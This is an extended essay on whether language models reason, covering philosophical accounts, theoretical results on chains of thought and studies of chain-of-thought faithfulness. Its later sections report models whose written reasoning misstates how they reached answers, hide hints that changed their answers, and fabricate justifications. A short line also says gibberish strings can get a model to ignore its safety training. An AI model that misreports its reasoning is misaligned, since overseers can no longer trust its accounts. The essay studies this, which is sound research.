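In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom compares a person with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing. The parrot may pick out red things as reliably as the person does. But the person knows that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green all over, and that anything scarlet is red. When she calls something red, she commits herself to what follows from that claim, and others may ask what entitles her to make it. According to Brandom, she has a concept of red because she has mastered these connections, while the parrot has only a trained response.

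A language model that has learned from text alone has almost the opposite abilities to Brandom's parrot. It has never seen a colour, but it can write what follows from a thing's being red and what would count against it. It is less able to bear commitments. If a woman says that a wall is red and later that it is green, people hold this against her and may trust her less the next day. A model may withdraw a claim when a user objects, but unless it has a record of earlier conversations, it begins the next one with no commitment to what it said before. A man who can't form new memories is in a similar position, and we still say he draws conclusions while he is talking.

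Brandom's contrast has its own weakness because it does not exclude Block's machine, which would have a sensible reply stored for every question about what follows from "red". To exclude the machine, Brandom would have to require that a speaker work out such connections, not merely give answers consistent with them.

The philosopher Danielle Macbeth, in an essay for Glass Bead, distinguishes mechanical and mathematical ways of reading signs. To add 7 and 5, someone can draw seven strokes, draw five more and count them all. If they read the strokes mechanically, they see twelve things, and counting reveals what was already on the page. Someone reading mathematically takes the seven strokes as a single sign that displays what the number seven is, and constructs a sign for twelve from the signs for seven and five. Numerals such as 375 also allow both readings.

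Macbeth grants that people can calculate mechanically, so a pupil who carries the 1 from habit may be thinking in essentially the way a machine does. She also holds that people can read for meaning, and concludes that it is "demonstrably false" that people and machines think in precisely the same sense. But she accepts that a machine can mimic the mathematician's work, so we can't tell from the work alone whether it was produced by reading for meaning.

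### Reasoning about what to aim at

The philosopher Sasha Mudd heard a computer scientist tell an audience that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence. In a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon, which Science and Culture quotes, she objects that this revives David Hume's view of reason as the "slave of the passions", which finds means to ends that something else has chosen. She prefers Immanuel Kant's view, in which reasoning also involves judging whether an end is worth having and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as mere tools. A rational being can imagine a future, such as a repaired friendship, and act to bring it about.

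Mudd describes what it takes to be a rational agent, but making a single inference can take much less. The pupil who adds 36 and 59 doesn't ask whether the sum is worth doing. A burglar who sees an open window and concludes that he can get in has drawn a sound conclusion, though his aim is bad. A Kantian can answer that the pupil and the burglar could question their aims if they chose to, whereas a machine can't. This claim about machines is less clearly true of language models than of calculators. A model can write an objection to the purpose a user gives it and decline to help, though it does so because of its training. People also learned many of their standards from parents and teachers, so a Kantian has to explain why a model's training counts against it when a person's upbringing doesn't.

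Another Aeon essay starts from Hegel as well as Kant, and also holds that freedom makes us unique. Its author hopes to break freedom into its parts and so recreate it in machines.

### The clerk, the stored sums and the model

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the clerk with his rule book, the machine that stores 8,100 sums, and a language model that writes out the columns for 36 + 59.

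| What thinking or inferring requires | The clerk | The stored sums | The language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mental ability | Yes: he understands and follows instructions | Doubtful: it finds an entry but does no arithmetic | Yes, if working out a sum is such an ability |
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | Yes about which mark to write; no about numbers, since he doesn't know the marks stand for any | No: it doesn't represent one entry as supporting another | Unclear: it can write "so", but the word may not show why it took the step |
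| Applying a rule, with the result seeming right | Yes for the rules in his book; no sum seems right to him | No: it applies only a rule for finding entries, and presumably nothing seems right to it | Partly: it may have a general method, but nobody knows whether anything seems right to it |
| A conclusion whose standing depends on its grounds | Yes: his belief about the next mark is only as good as his reading of the rule | No: it draws each answer from a single entry and believes none of them | Only if it has beliefs or something close to them |
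| Knowing what follows from a claim | No: he couldn't say that 95 is more than 59 | No: it stores totals and no other connections | Largely yes in what it writes; doubtful as a lasting commitment |
| Being able to judge ends | Yes: he can ask whether the job is worth doing | No | Unclear: it writes such judgements, but training gave it the standards |

The clerk reasons by most of these standards, but his reasoning is about marks and rules. If he calculates at all, he doesn't know it. Nobody has a comparable description of the language model, because its written steps are about numbers but the process that produces them may not be.

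### Language models as Markov kernels

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that the usual definitions of reasoning don't fit what language models do. Most of the definitions he surveys describe thinking about something logically and systematically. He complains that researchers have come to call a model's output reasoning because of its format. One survey he discusses also allows for "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition and experience, and he finds it quite unclear what "reasoning" then means.

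Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel. This is a mathematical function that gives the probabilities of what comes next from the present state alone, however that state came about. For a language model, the state is the text so far, up to the greatest length the model can take in:

κ : X → Δ(V)

Here V is the model's vocabulary, X is the set of texts it can take as input, and Δ(V) is the set of all ways of dividing probability among the tokens in V. Training adjusts κ to match the training text. Højer argues that nothing in this training enforces logic, so any logic in the output is only "the logic of the data".

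He proposes to measure how close a kernel comes to being logical. If someone rewords a text without changing its logic, the model's probabilities for the next token should change by no more than a small amount, ε. And if y follows from x by some rule of logic, the model should nearly always continue x with y:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a model reads the two premises about last night's rain, followed by "so the streets are", and gives "wet" a probability of 0.97. Then δ is at least 0.03. If changing "streets" to "roads" lowers the probability to 0.90, ε is at least 0.07. Højer cites several papers in which models lack such consistency. He concludes that their apparent reasoning consists of statistical regularities, and that researchers should call it "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from sample data.

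The Markov description does little to support this conclusion. A kernel's next step depends only on its present state, but that state can hold a great deal of information. If the state is a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The description also fits a program that never breaks a rule of logic, and Turing's account of the clerk, whose next action depends only on his state of mind and the symbols he is looking at.

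Højer's case therefore depends on his claim about training, which covers only part of how developers now make models. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, whether or not they resembled any existing text. Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee consistency either, but it can favour methods that work over methods that are merely common in the data.

Another problem with his δ is that it can be large for a reasoner who never makes a mistake. Suppose that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet and the river is high. A perfect logician could state either conclusion first. But the probabilities of two different continuations can't both be more than one half, so her δ would be at least 0.5.

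People also fail the test of rewording. Højer takes the principle of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who reported in 1981 how people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the description said that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When it said that 400 people would die, 22% of another group did. These people were inconsistent as a group, but we don't conclude that they never reason. Højer's proposed vocabulary may not help much either, since philosophers such as Boghossian use "inference" for the activity whose presence in machines is in dispute.

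### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept that earlier language models resembled "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues used in 2021 for programs that string together probable words without understanding them. But they argue that reasoning models are different, because these models build on the steps they have already written and correct some of their own mistakes.

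They propose that the model simulates a person thinking aloud, and that this simulation is itself a kind of reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be "purely behavioral". They do not claim that the models understand their own output, and they see little reason so far to believe that a chain of thought puts into words an exact manipulation of symbols inside the model. They concede that this simulated reasoning is brittle. The models lack common sense, and one wrong step can spoil everything that comes after it.

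Critics such as Felin and Holweg, writing in 2024, argued that people reason from theories about causes, whereas models have only data. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people, most of the time, predict from experience and use shortcuts they couldn't justify, rather than reasoning like Aristotle or Newton. People also learned much of their reasoning as children by copying others. A rule that excluded models for not grasping principles would also exclude much of this human reasoning, including that of a pupil who carries the 1 correctly because her teacher does, without knowing why it works.

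This is a good argument against requiring insight into every step, and Siegel's cases support it. Kempt and Lavie's comparison with what Kahneman calls fast thinking is less convincing. Fast thinking is automatic and usually leaves no trace of steps. A chain of thought looks more like slow thinking, though its critics doubt whether the resemblance is more than superficial. Kempt and Lavie also say that training rewards a logically sound path to the answer, but DeepSeek did not reward this when training R1-Zero.

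The phrase "purely behavioral" is also stronger than Kempt and Lavie's argument requires. A machine that printed a stored account of carrying the 1 would behave, for that one sum, like a pupil thinking aloud. Kempt and Lavie would presumably deny that it reasons, since it produces nothing new and doesn't use what it prints. But whether a system uses its own steps is a fact about its process, which its behaviour on one occasion doesn't reveal. On the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found that the chain hardly affected the answer, the model was barely doing what Kempt and Lavie call simulated reasoning.

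## Do the steps a language model writes do any of the work?

Researchers test whether a model uses its chain of thought by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, they still have to explain why. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out two competing accounts. The text may help because it contains useful facts, operations and intermediate results, or the words may hardly matter and writing more tokens helps by giving the model more computation before it answers.

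### Why writing helps at all

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but it can build only on results from the layers below. A model with 48 layers therefore has 48 successive stages in which to produce a token, however hard the question is. It can carry out a longer chain of steps only by writing tokens and reading them back in the next round. Paper likewise lets the clerk carry out a long calculation while holding only the current step in his head.

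Suppose the question is 347 × 586. A pupil with paper writes:

347 × 6 = 2,082

347 × 80 = 27,760

347 × 500 = 173,500

2,082 + 27,760 + 173,500 = 203,342

Even the first line takes three single-digit products and two carries. A model that answers immediately has to fit all nine products, the carries and the additions into the rounds that print the answer. It also has to print the leftmost digits first, although these depend on carries from the right. A model that writes out the working needs much less computation for each token. It doesn't need the 6 or the 500 while it writes 27,760, and it can read the three partial results from its own text when it adds them.

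Writing out the steps helps a model multiply three-digit numbers, but it isn't strictly necessary. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a large model could store every product, and mathematicians know how to build fixed-depth circuits that multiply numbers of any length. But training may not find such a circuit. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on one task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. Without writing out steps, the models got only a quarter of the longest problems right.

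### What a chain adds to a transformer's power

For some problems, writing does seem to be necessary. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how many tokens it may write before answering. Let n be the length of the question and t(n) the number of tokens. Their central result is

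TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine can solve in roughly t(n) steps, and excludes every problem that requires a Turing machine to use more than roughly t(n) + log n squares of tape. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the first of these bounds by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk, so their transformer in effect does the clerk's job, using its own text as the paper.

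| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no problem where it helps |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve in one reading of the question, and perhaps some others |
| Up to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n |

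These results apply to somewhat idealised transformers. To imitate a Turing machine, for example, the transformer must divide its attention equally among the earlier tokens it selects and ignore the rest. The claim that a transformer needs more than a very short chain relies on conjectures that specialists widely believe but nobody has proved. The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it.

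He and colleagues tested trained models on a problem of this kind. The problem amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and naming its final orientation. If the usual conjectures are right, a circuit of fixed depth can do no better than guess once the list is long enough. Small transformers that wrote down the result after every rotation were always right, even on lists of 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that recorded only some of the results also did no better than guessing. Adding layers let models without a chain handle longer lists but didn't prevent them from failing. Two-layer models failed on lists of 16 and four-layer models on lists of 64, where eight-layer models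 were still 89% accurate.

On this task, the model has to write its intermediate results down, though it could do so in a code of its own.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of such experiments on a 175-billion-parameter model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

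They also had a second model insert a mistake into the first model's steps and let the first model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people in an invented country own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake carried through to the answer, as it would for a pupil.

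The model seems to have relied on the chain mostly on questions it couldn't answer well without one. It scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without a chain, but a chain raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. On a set of logic questions, however, the chains often changed the answer but raised the score by only one percentage point.

Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any of the eight sets, and rewording the chain made little difference. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither extra computation alone nor a code hidden in the wording explained the benefit of the chains. But a model may gain nothing from dots because it has never learned to use them. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models to use meaningless filler tokens, and the models gained some of the benefit of a chain.

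He and his colleagues explain that such tokens let a model do more computations in parallel but not more in sequence. For example, to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a model could check different combinations at different dots. But the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from one round of computation to the next. They can help with problems that split into independent parts but not with a long series of rotations.

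Experiments with worked examples in the prompt seemed to support the view that written steps help by providing extra computation. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* describes earlier work in which longer steps in the examples raised scores on eight benchmarks, and even incorrect examples could help if they were long enough. The paper objects that such experiments must lengthen the steps without adding useful content, and it argues that content matters more than length. It also warns about automatic graders that only search the output for the right string, which had false-positive rates of 50–64% in its own early checks.

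### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on steps that belonged to a different problem. They used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, because a standard search procedure called A* solves these in steps that a program can check. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest score,

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A square that is 12 moves from the start, and 5 columns and 3 rows from the goal, scores 12 + 8 = 20. The procedure then adds the square's neighbours to the list and repeats. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote out every such operation as text, which gave them chains of thought with one exact meaning.

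They trained three versions of a small model (about 380 million parameters) from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The training data for the first version contained only mazes and their solutions. The data for the second also included the correct A* trace before each solution, and the data for the third had a trace from a different maze in its place. The table shows how many new mazes each version solved.

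| Training text | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Traces of other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The version trained on other mazes' traces did about as well as the version trained on correct ones, though it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving. When the researchers trained on cave-like mazes instead, the model trained on wrong traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Further training that rewarded correct solutions improved both kinds of model but didn't reliably make their traces more valid. In an experiment with a smaller training set, mixing correct and wrong traces worked worse than using either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces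 matter more than correct ones.

They also report that models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution after an invalid trace. This is weaker evidence that the written steps don't help produce the answer, because on familiar mazes 97.7% of the correct solutions came after a valid trace. A single illegal operation also invalidates a whole trace, which may be thousands of tokens long, but a trace with one error could still be useful.

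The trace of another maze can't serve as memory for the maze being solved, because it contains no results about that maze. Its benefit must come from something else. The additional tokens may give the model more parallel computation, as dots can. Predicting traces during training may also teach a model which squares are neighbours, or the traces may, as Valmeekam and colleagues speculate, make a new problem more like what the model has seen before. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It is also compatible with He and colleagues' theorem, under which irrelevant text can help with any problem that fixed-depth computation can solve. The model also writes the solution one move at a time, so even the version trained only on solutions has some written memory.

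### The case against calling it thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue from these and similar results that researchers should drop the words "thinking" and "reasoning trace". They accept that the intermediate text improves models' answers, and they do not criticize research into how it does so. They object to the assumption that a reader can follow the text as a series of logical steps to the answer.

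Some of their evidence comes from larger models that had already learned from ordinary text. In one of the group's studies, models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers did better at answering questions than models trained on correct steps. Other researchers trained a model on chains of mathematical steps full of wrong operations, and it still improved greatly. The group also found that people who saw a model's chain beside its answer trusted the answer more, whether or not the answer was right. This is a practical reason to be careful about calling the text reasoning, even if some of it turns out to be.

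Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing about the "aha" moment. DeepSeek had pointed out that its model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly realised something. They reply that a person's "aha" marks a change of internal state, whereas the model has no such state and its next round differs from the last only by one extra token. They are right that the word alone isn't evidence of an insight. But one token can greatly change what follows. A chain that has reached "so the answer is 20" will probably continue differently after "wait" than after "therefore". The model also computed something before it wrote "aha", and they don't examine what that was.

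They suggest treating the chain as an addition A to the task T that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Such an addition need not mean anything to a person. Some strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training. A teacher's hint also fits the formula, but it helps through its meaning. Researchers have to look at how an addition works to tell which kind it is.

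### Sentences that steer the answer

He and colleagues also tested large reasoning models that write their chains in ordinary language: three DeepSeek models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. After each model finished its chain, they replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer at once. The models clearly needed what they had written, since accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems.

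Putting the sentences of the chain in random order lowered the score by at most 4.5 points, whereas scrambling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting them all. The researchers shuffled chains that were already complete, so the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer, and the result doesn't show whether the order of the argument matters. When they kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's chains on the AIME problems, the model answered 13%, 33% and 60% correctly. The part they kept already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) similarly finds that models given both reasoning and a final answer in the prompt depend mainly on the answer. To learn whether the argument helps to produce the answer, researchers have to interfere while the model is still writing.

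Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence S, the researchers had the model write 100 new continuations with S in place and 100 from just before it. From the second group they kept those in which the model had written something different in meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences. They then measured

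importance of S = D( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two groups give each final answer equally often and grows as they diverge.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning "Wait", mattered more on this measure than sentences that recalled facts or contained calculations. Many calculations hardly affected the outcome because an earlier plan had made them almost certain to follow.

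One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, and the model's first steps led toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and attributed the discrepancy to the leading zero.

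Lanham and colleagues would have cut the chain just after sentence 13, which would make that sentence look useless because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. Truncation can therefore underestimate how much a plan contributes.

This case supports the account based on content. A sentence proposing a conversion led to the conversion, which led to the right answer. Ordinary labels such as "plan" and "calculation" help predict which sentences matter, which would be surprising if a sentence in an unreadable code could have had the same effect. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and ten problems of medium difficulty for one model are a small sample.

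*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. The experiment inserted hints into the chains of three models, including the full DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and compared 30,000 of the resulting answers with 15,000 ordinary ones. The paper concludes that the traces do influence the answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that better scores with written steps don't show whether the text, the added computation or the model's hidden states account for the improvement. Strong evidence for the text's role would require experiments that change the text while keeping the amount of serial computation fixed. Inserting a short hint comes fairly close to this, since it changes the chain's content without adding much to its length.

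### How far the maze results carry over

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model more than 20 times larger and already trained on a great deal of text. After training on solutions alone, it solved 99.7% of familiar mazes, so traces could add almost nothing on those. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on solutions alone, 99.3% after training on correct traces and 76.6% after training on wrong ones. On caves with loops, training on solutions alone worked best, at 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for wrong ones.

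They consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones because training on wrong traces raised accuracy far above that of the untrained Qwen3-8B. But the relevant comparison is with training on solutions alone, and wrong traces brought no real benefit over that on any type of maze. Their most striking finding therefore did not hold for the larger model, though correct traces didn't help consistently either.

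The small maze models also had no language except maze descriptions and traces, and learned their traces by copying. A large model has already learned how people use words like "convert" and "check", and can use this when it reads its own text. Rewarding it for correct answers then favours any text that helps, readable or not. The maze experiments are enough to refute the general claim that written steps can help only through their meaning, but they don't show how often the text of large models helps for reasons other than its meaning. The results in *Thought Anchors* suggest that this isn't the usual case on hard mathematics.

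If the text helps the model regardless of what it means, that counts against applying the step criterion to the text. A trace from a different maze may consist of good steps, but they are not steps towards this maze's solution, so we can't cite them as the reasoning that produced it. The model still found a path, though, and its internal computation may have gone through suitable steps. Swapping the traces doesn't test whether it did. Similarly, if a pupil hums while she adds 36 and 59, the humming may help her concentrate. The tune contains no arithmetic, but we don't conclude from this that she isn't adding.

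The rotation task is different because the model has to use the text it writes to reach the answer. If the step criterion applies to a model solving this task, it applies to the hidden computation and the written results together, much as the clerk's procedure includes both what he does in his head and what he writes on paper.

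## Do a model's written steps tell us how it reached its answer?

To find out whether a chain of thought correctly describes how a model reached its answer, researchers need evidence other than the model's own words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) obtained such evidence by looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it worked on problems such as 36 + 59.

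### How Claude added 36 and 59

A single unit inside a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activity with 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They diagrammed which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the diagram.

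For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, which used only the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. Like the pupil, the model had memorised its one-digit sums, but they found nothing corresponding to carrying the 1.

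Yet when they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it reported carrying the 1. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features involved. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually mention carrying. It learned to add as training adjusted it to predict the right numbers, and neither process required the explanation to match the method.

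Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought and can't have helped produce the 95. If the model had written out the columns first, it could have used the carried 1, and the explanation might have been true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It compares a chain that feeds back into the reasoning to a person thinking out loud, and points out that a chain generated for a system that doesn't use one plays no role in it.

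The researchers knew Claude's report was false only because they had found the process it used, so the false report doesn't show that there was no process. That process also did more than retrieve a stored sum. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model read a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A machine that only looked up its 8,100 sums couldn't do this. Someone who accepts the step criterion should therefore judge the model by these hidden steps rather than by what it said about carrying.

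Other models also seem to add by methods not taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add by manipulating the helix, using a procedure the researchers call the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

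A model can also go through intermediate steps without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside this two-step path. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

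### The hint test

Most studies of faithfulness don't look inside the model. They use a hint instead, in four steps:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
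4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of these changed answers whose chain mentions the hint. Step 3 is a little uncertain because a model that picks its words partly at random sometimes changes its answer even without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe one version, in which the correct option in the prompt was always in the same position, such as B. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often picked B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The chains contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this refutes the simple view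 that the question affects the answer only through the chain. That view was never very plausible, since the question is still in the model's input when it writes the answer.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions from two standard academic benchmarks. They used six types of hint: a user's or expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern marking the right option, an answer in the question's metadata, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message offering an answer obtained without authorisation. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Written reasoning that left out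 the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

A failure to mention the hint doesn't reveal what the model did with it. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues could see what happened inside the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a figure it had obtained internally by dividing 4 by 5. Whenever the researchers changed the suggested result, the model's written steps ended at the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 regardless of the hint. The same model can therefore describe an easy calculation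 accurately and make up a description of one it can't do.

Young tested the six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low disclosure is not inevitable in reasoning models. The rates depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. They were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%, and were 53.9% for hints that gave users' opinions.

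The exact figures are less precise than they look. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on users' opinions some classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence internally and systematically suppress it in their output. But a chain of thought is also output, and a final answer is normally much shorter, so the difference may only reflect what models leave out when they summarise.

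Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a misleading hint creates a conflict that the model has to work through in writing, but it can follow a helpful one without comment.

### Contradictions without a hint

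In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models misreport their reasons on ordinary questions, when researchers haven't set a trap for them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The two questions in each pair differ only in the order of the things compared, so one answer has to be yes and the other no.

In one pair, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. A typical chain correctly reached the answer no by placing India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. For the reverse question, the model generated an argument that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the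 second. Either chain would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

Arcuschin and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general tendency to answer yes, or no, to questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
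| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not disclose three quarters of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test but contradicted itself on only 2 of these 4,834 pairs. The two results don't conflict, because the tests measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could answer both questions in a pair correctly from memory and invent a derivation for each.

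They suspect that the models lean towards an answer first and then write a justification, partly because they could detect some of this leaning inside a model before its reasoning began. However, they haven't established that this is the cause. The wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and the model might then actually reason from those facts to the wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, as when someone correctly remembers why she made a decision.

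### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They break faithfulness down into four conditions:

- Relevance: changing a step should make a difference to the conclusion.
- Dependence: the conclusion should result from the stated reasoning and not from some hidden factor.
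- Completeness: the chain should disclose every critical cause, though not every detail.
- Soundness: the reasoning should meet the relevant standards, such as logic.

The fourth condition, soundness, doesn't belong in the list. If a pupil gets 85 because she forgot the carried 1, and writes down exactly what she did, her account is faithful even though her reasoning is bad. Barez and colleagues admit, for this reason, that soundness isn't strictly required, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

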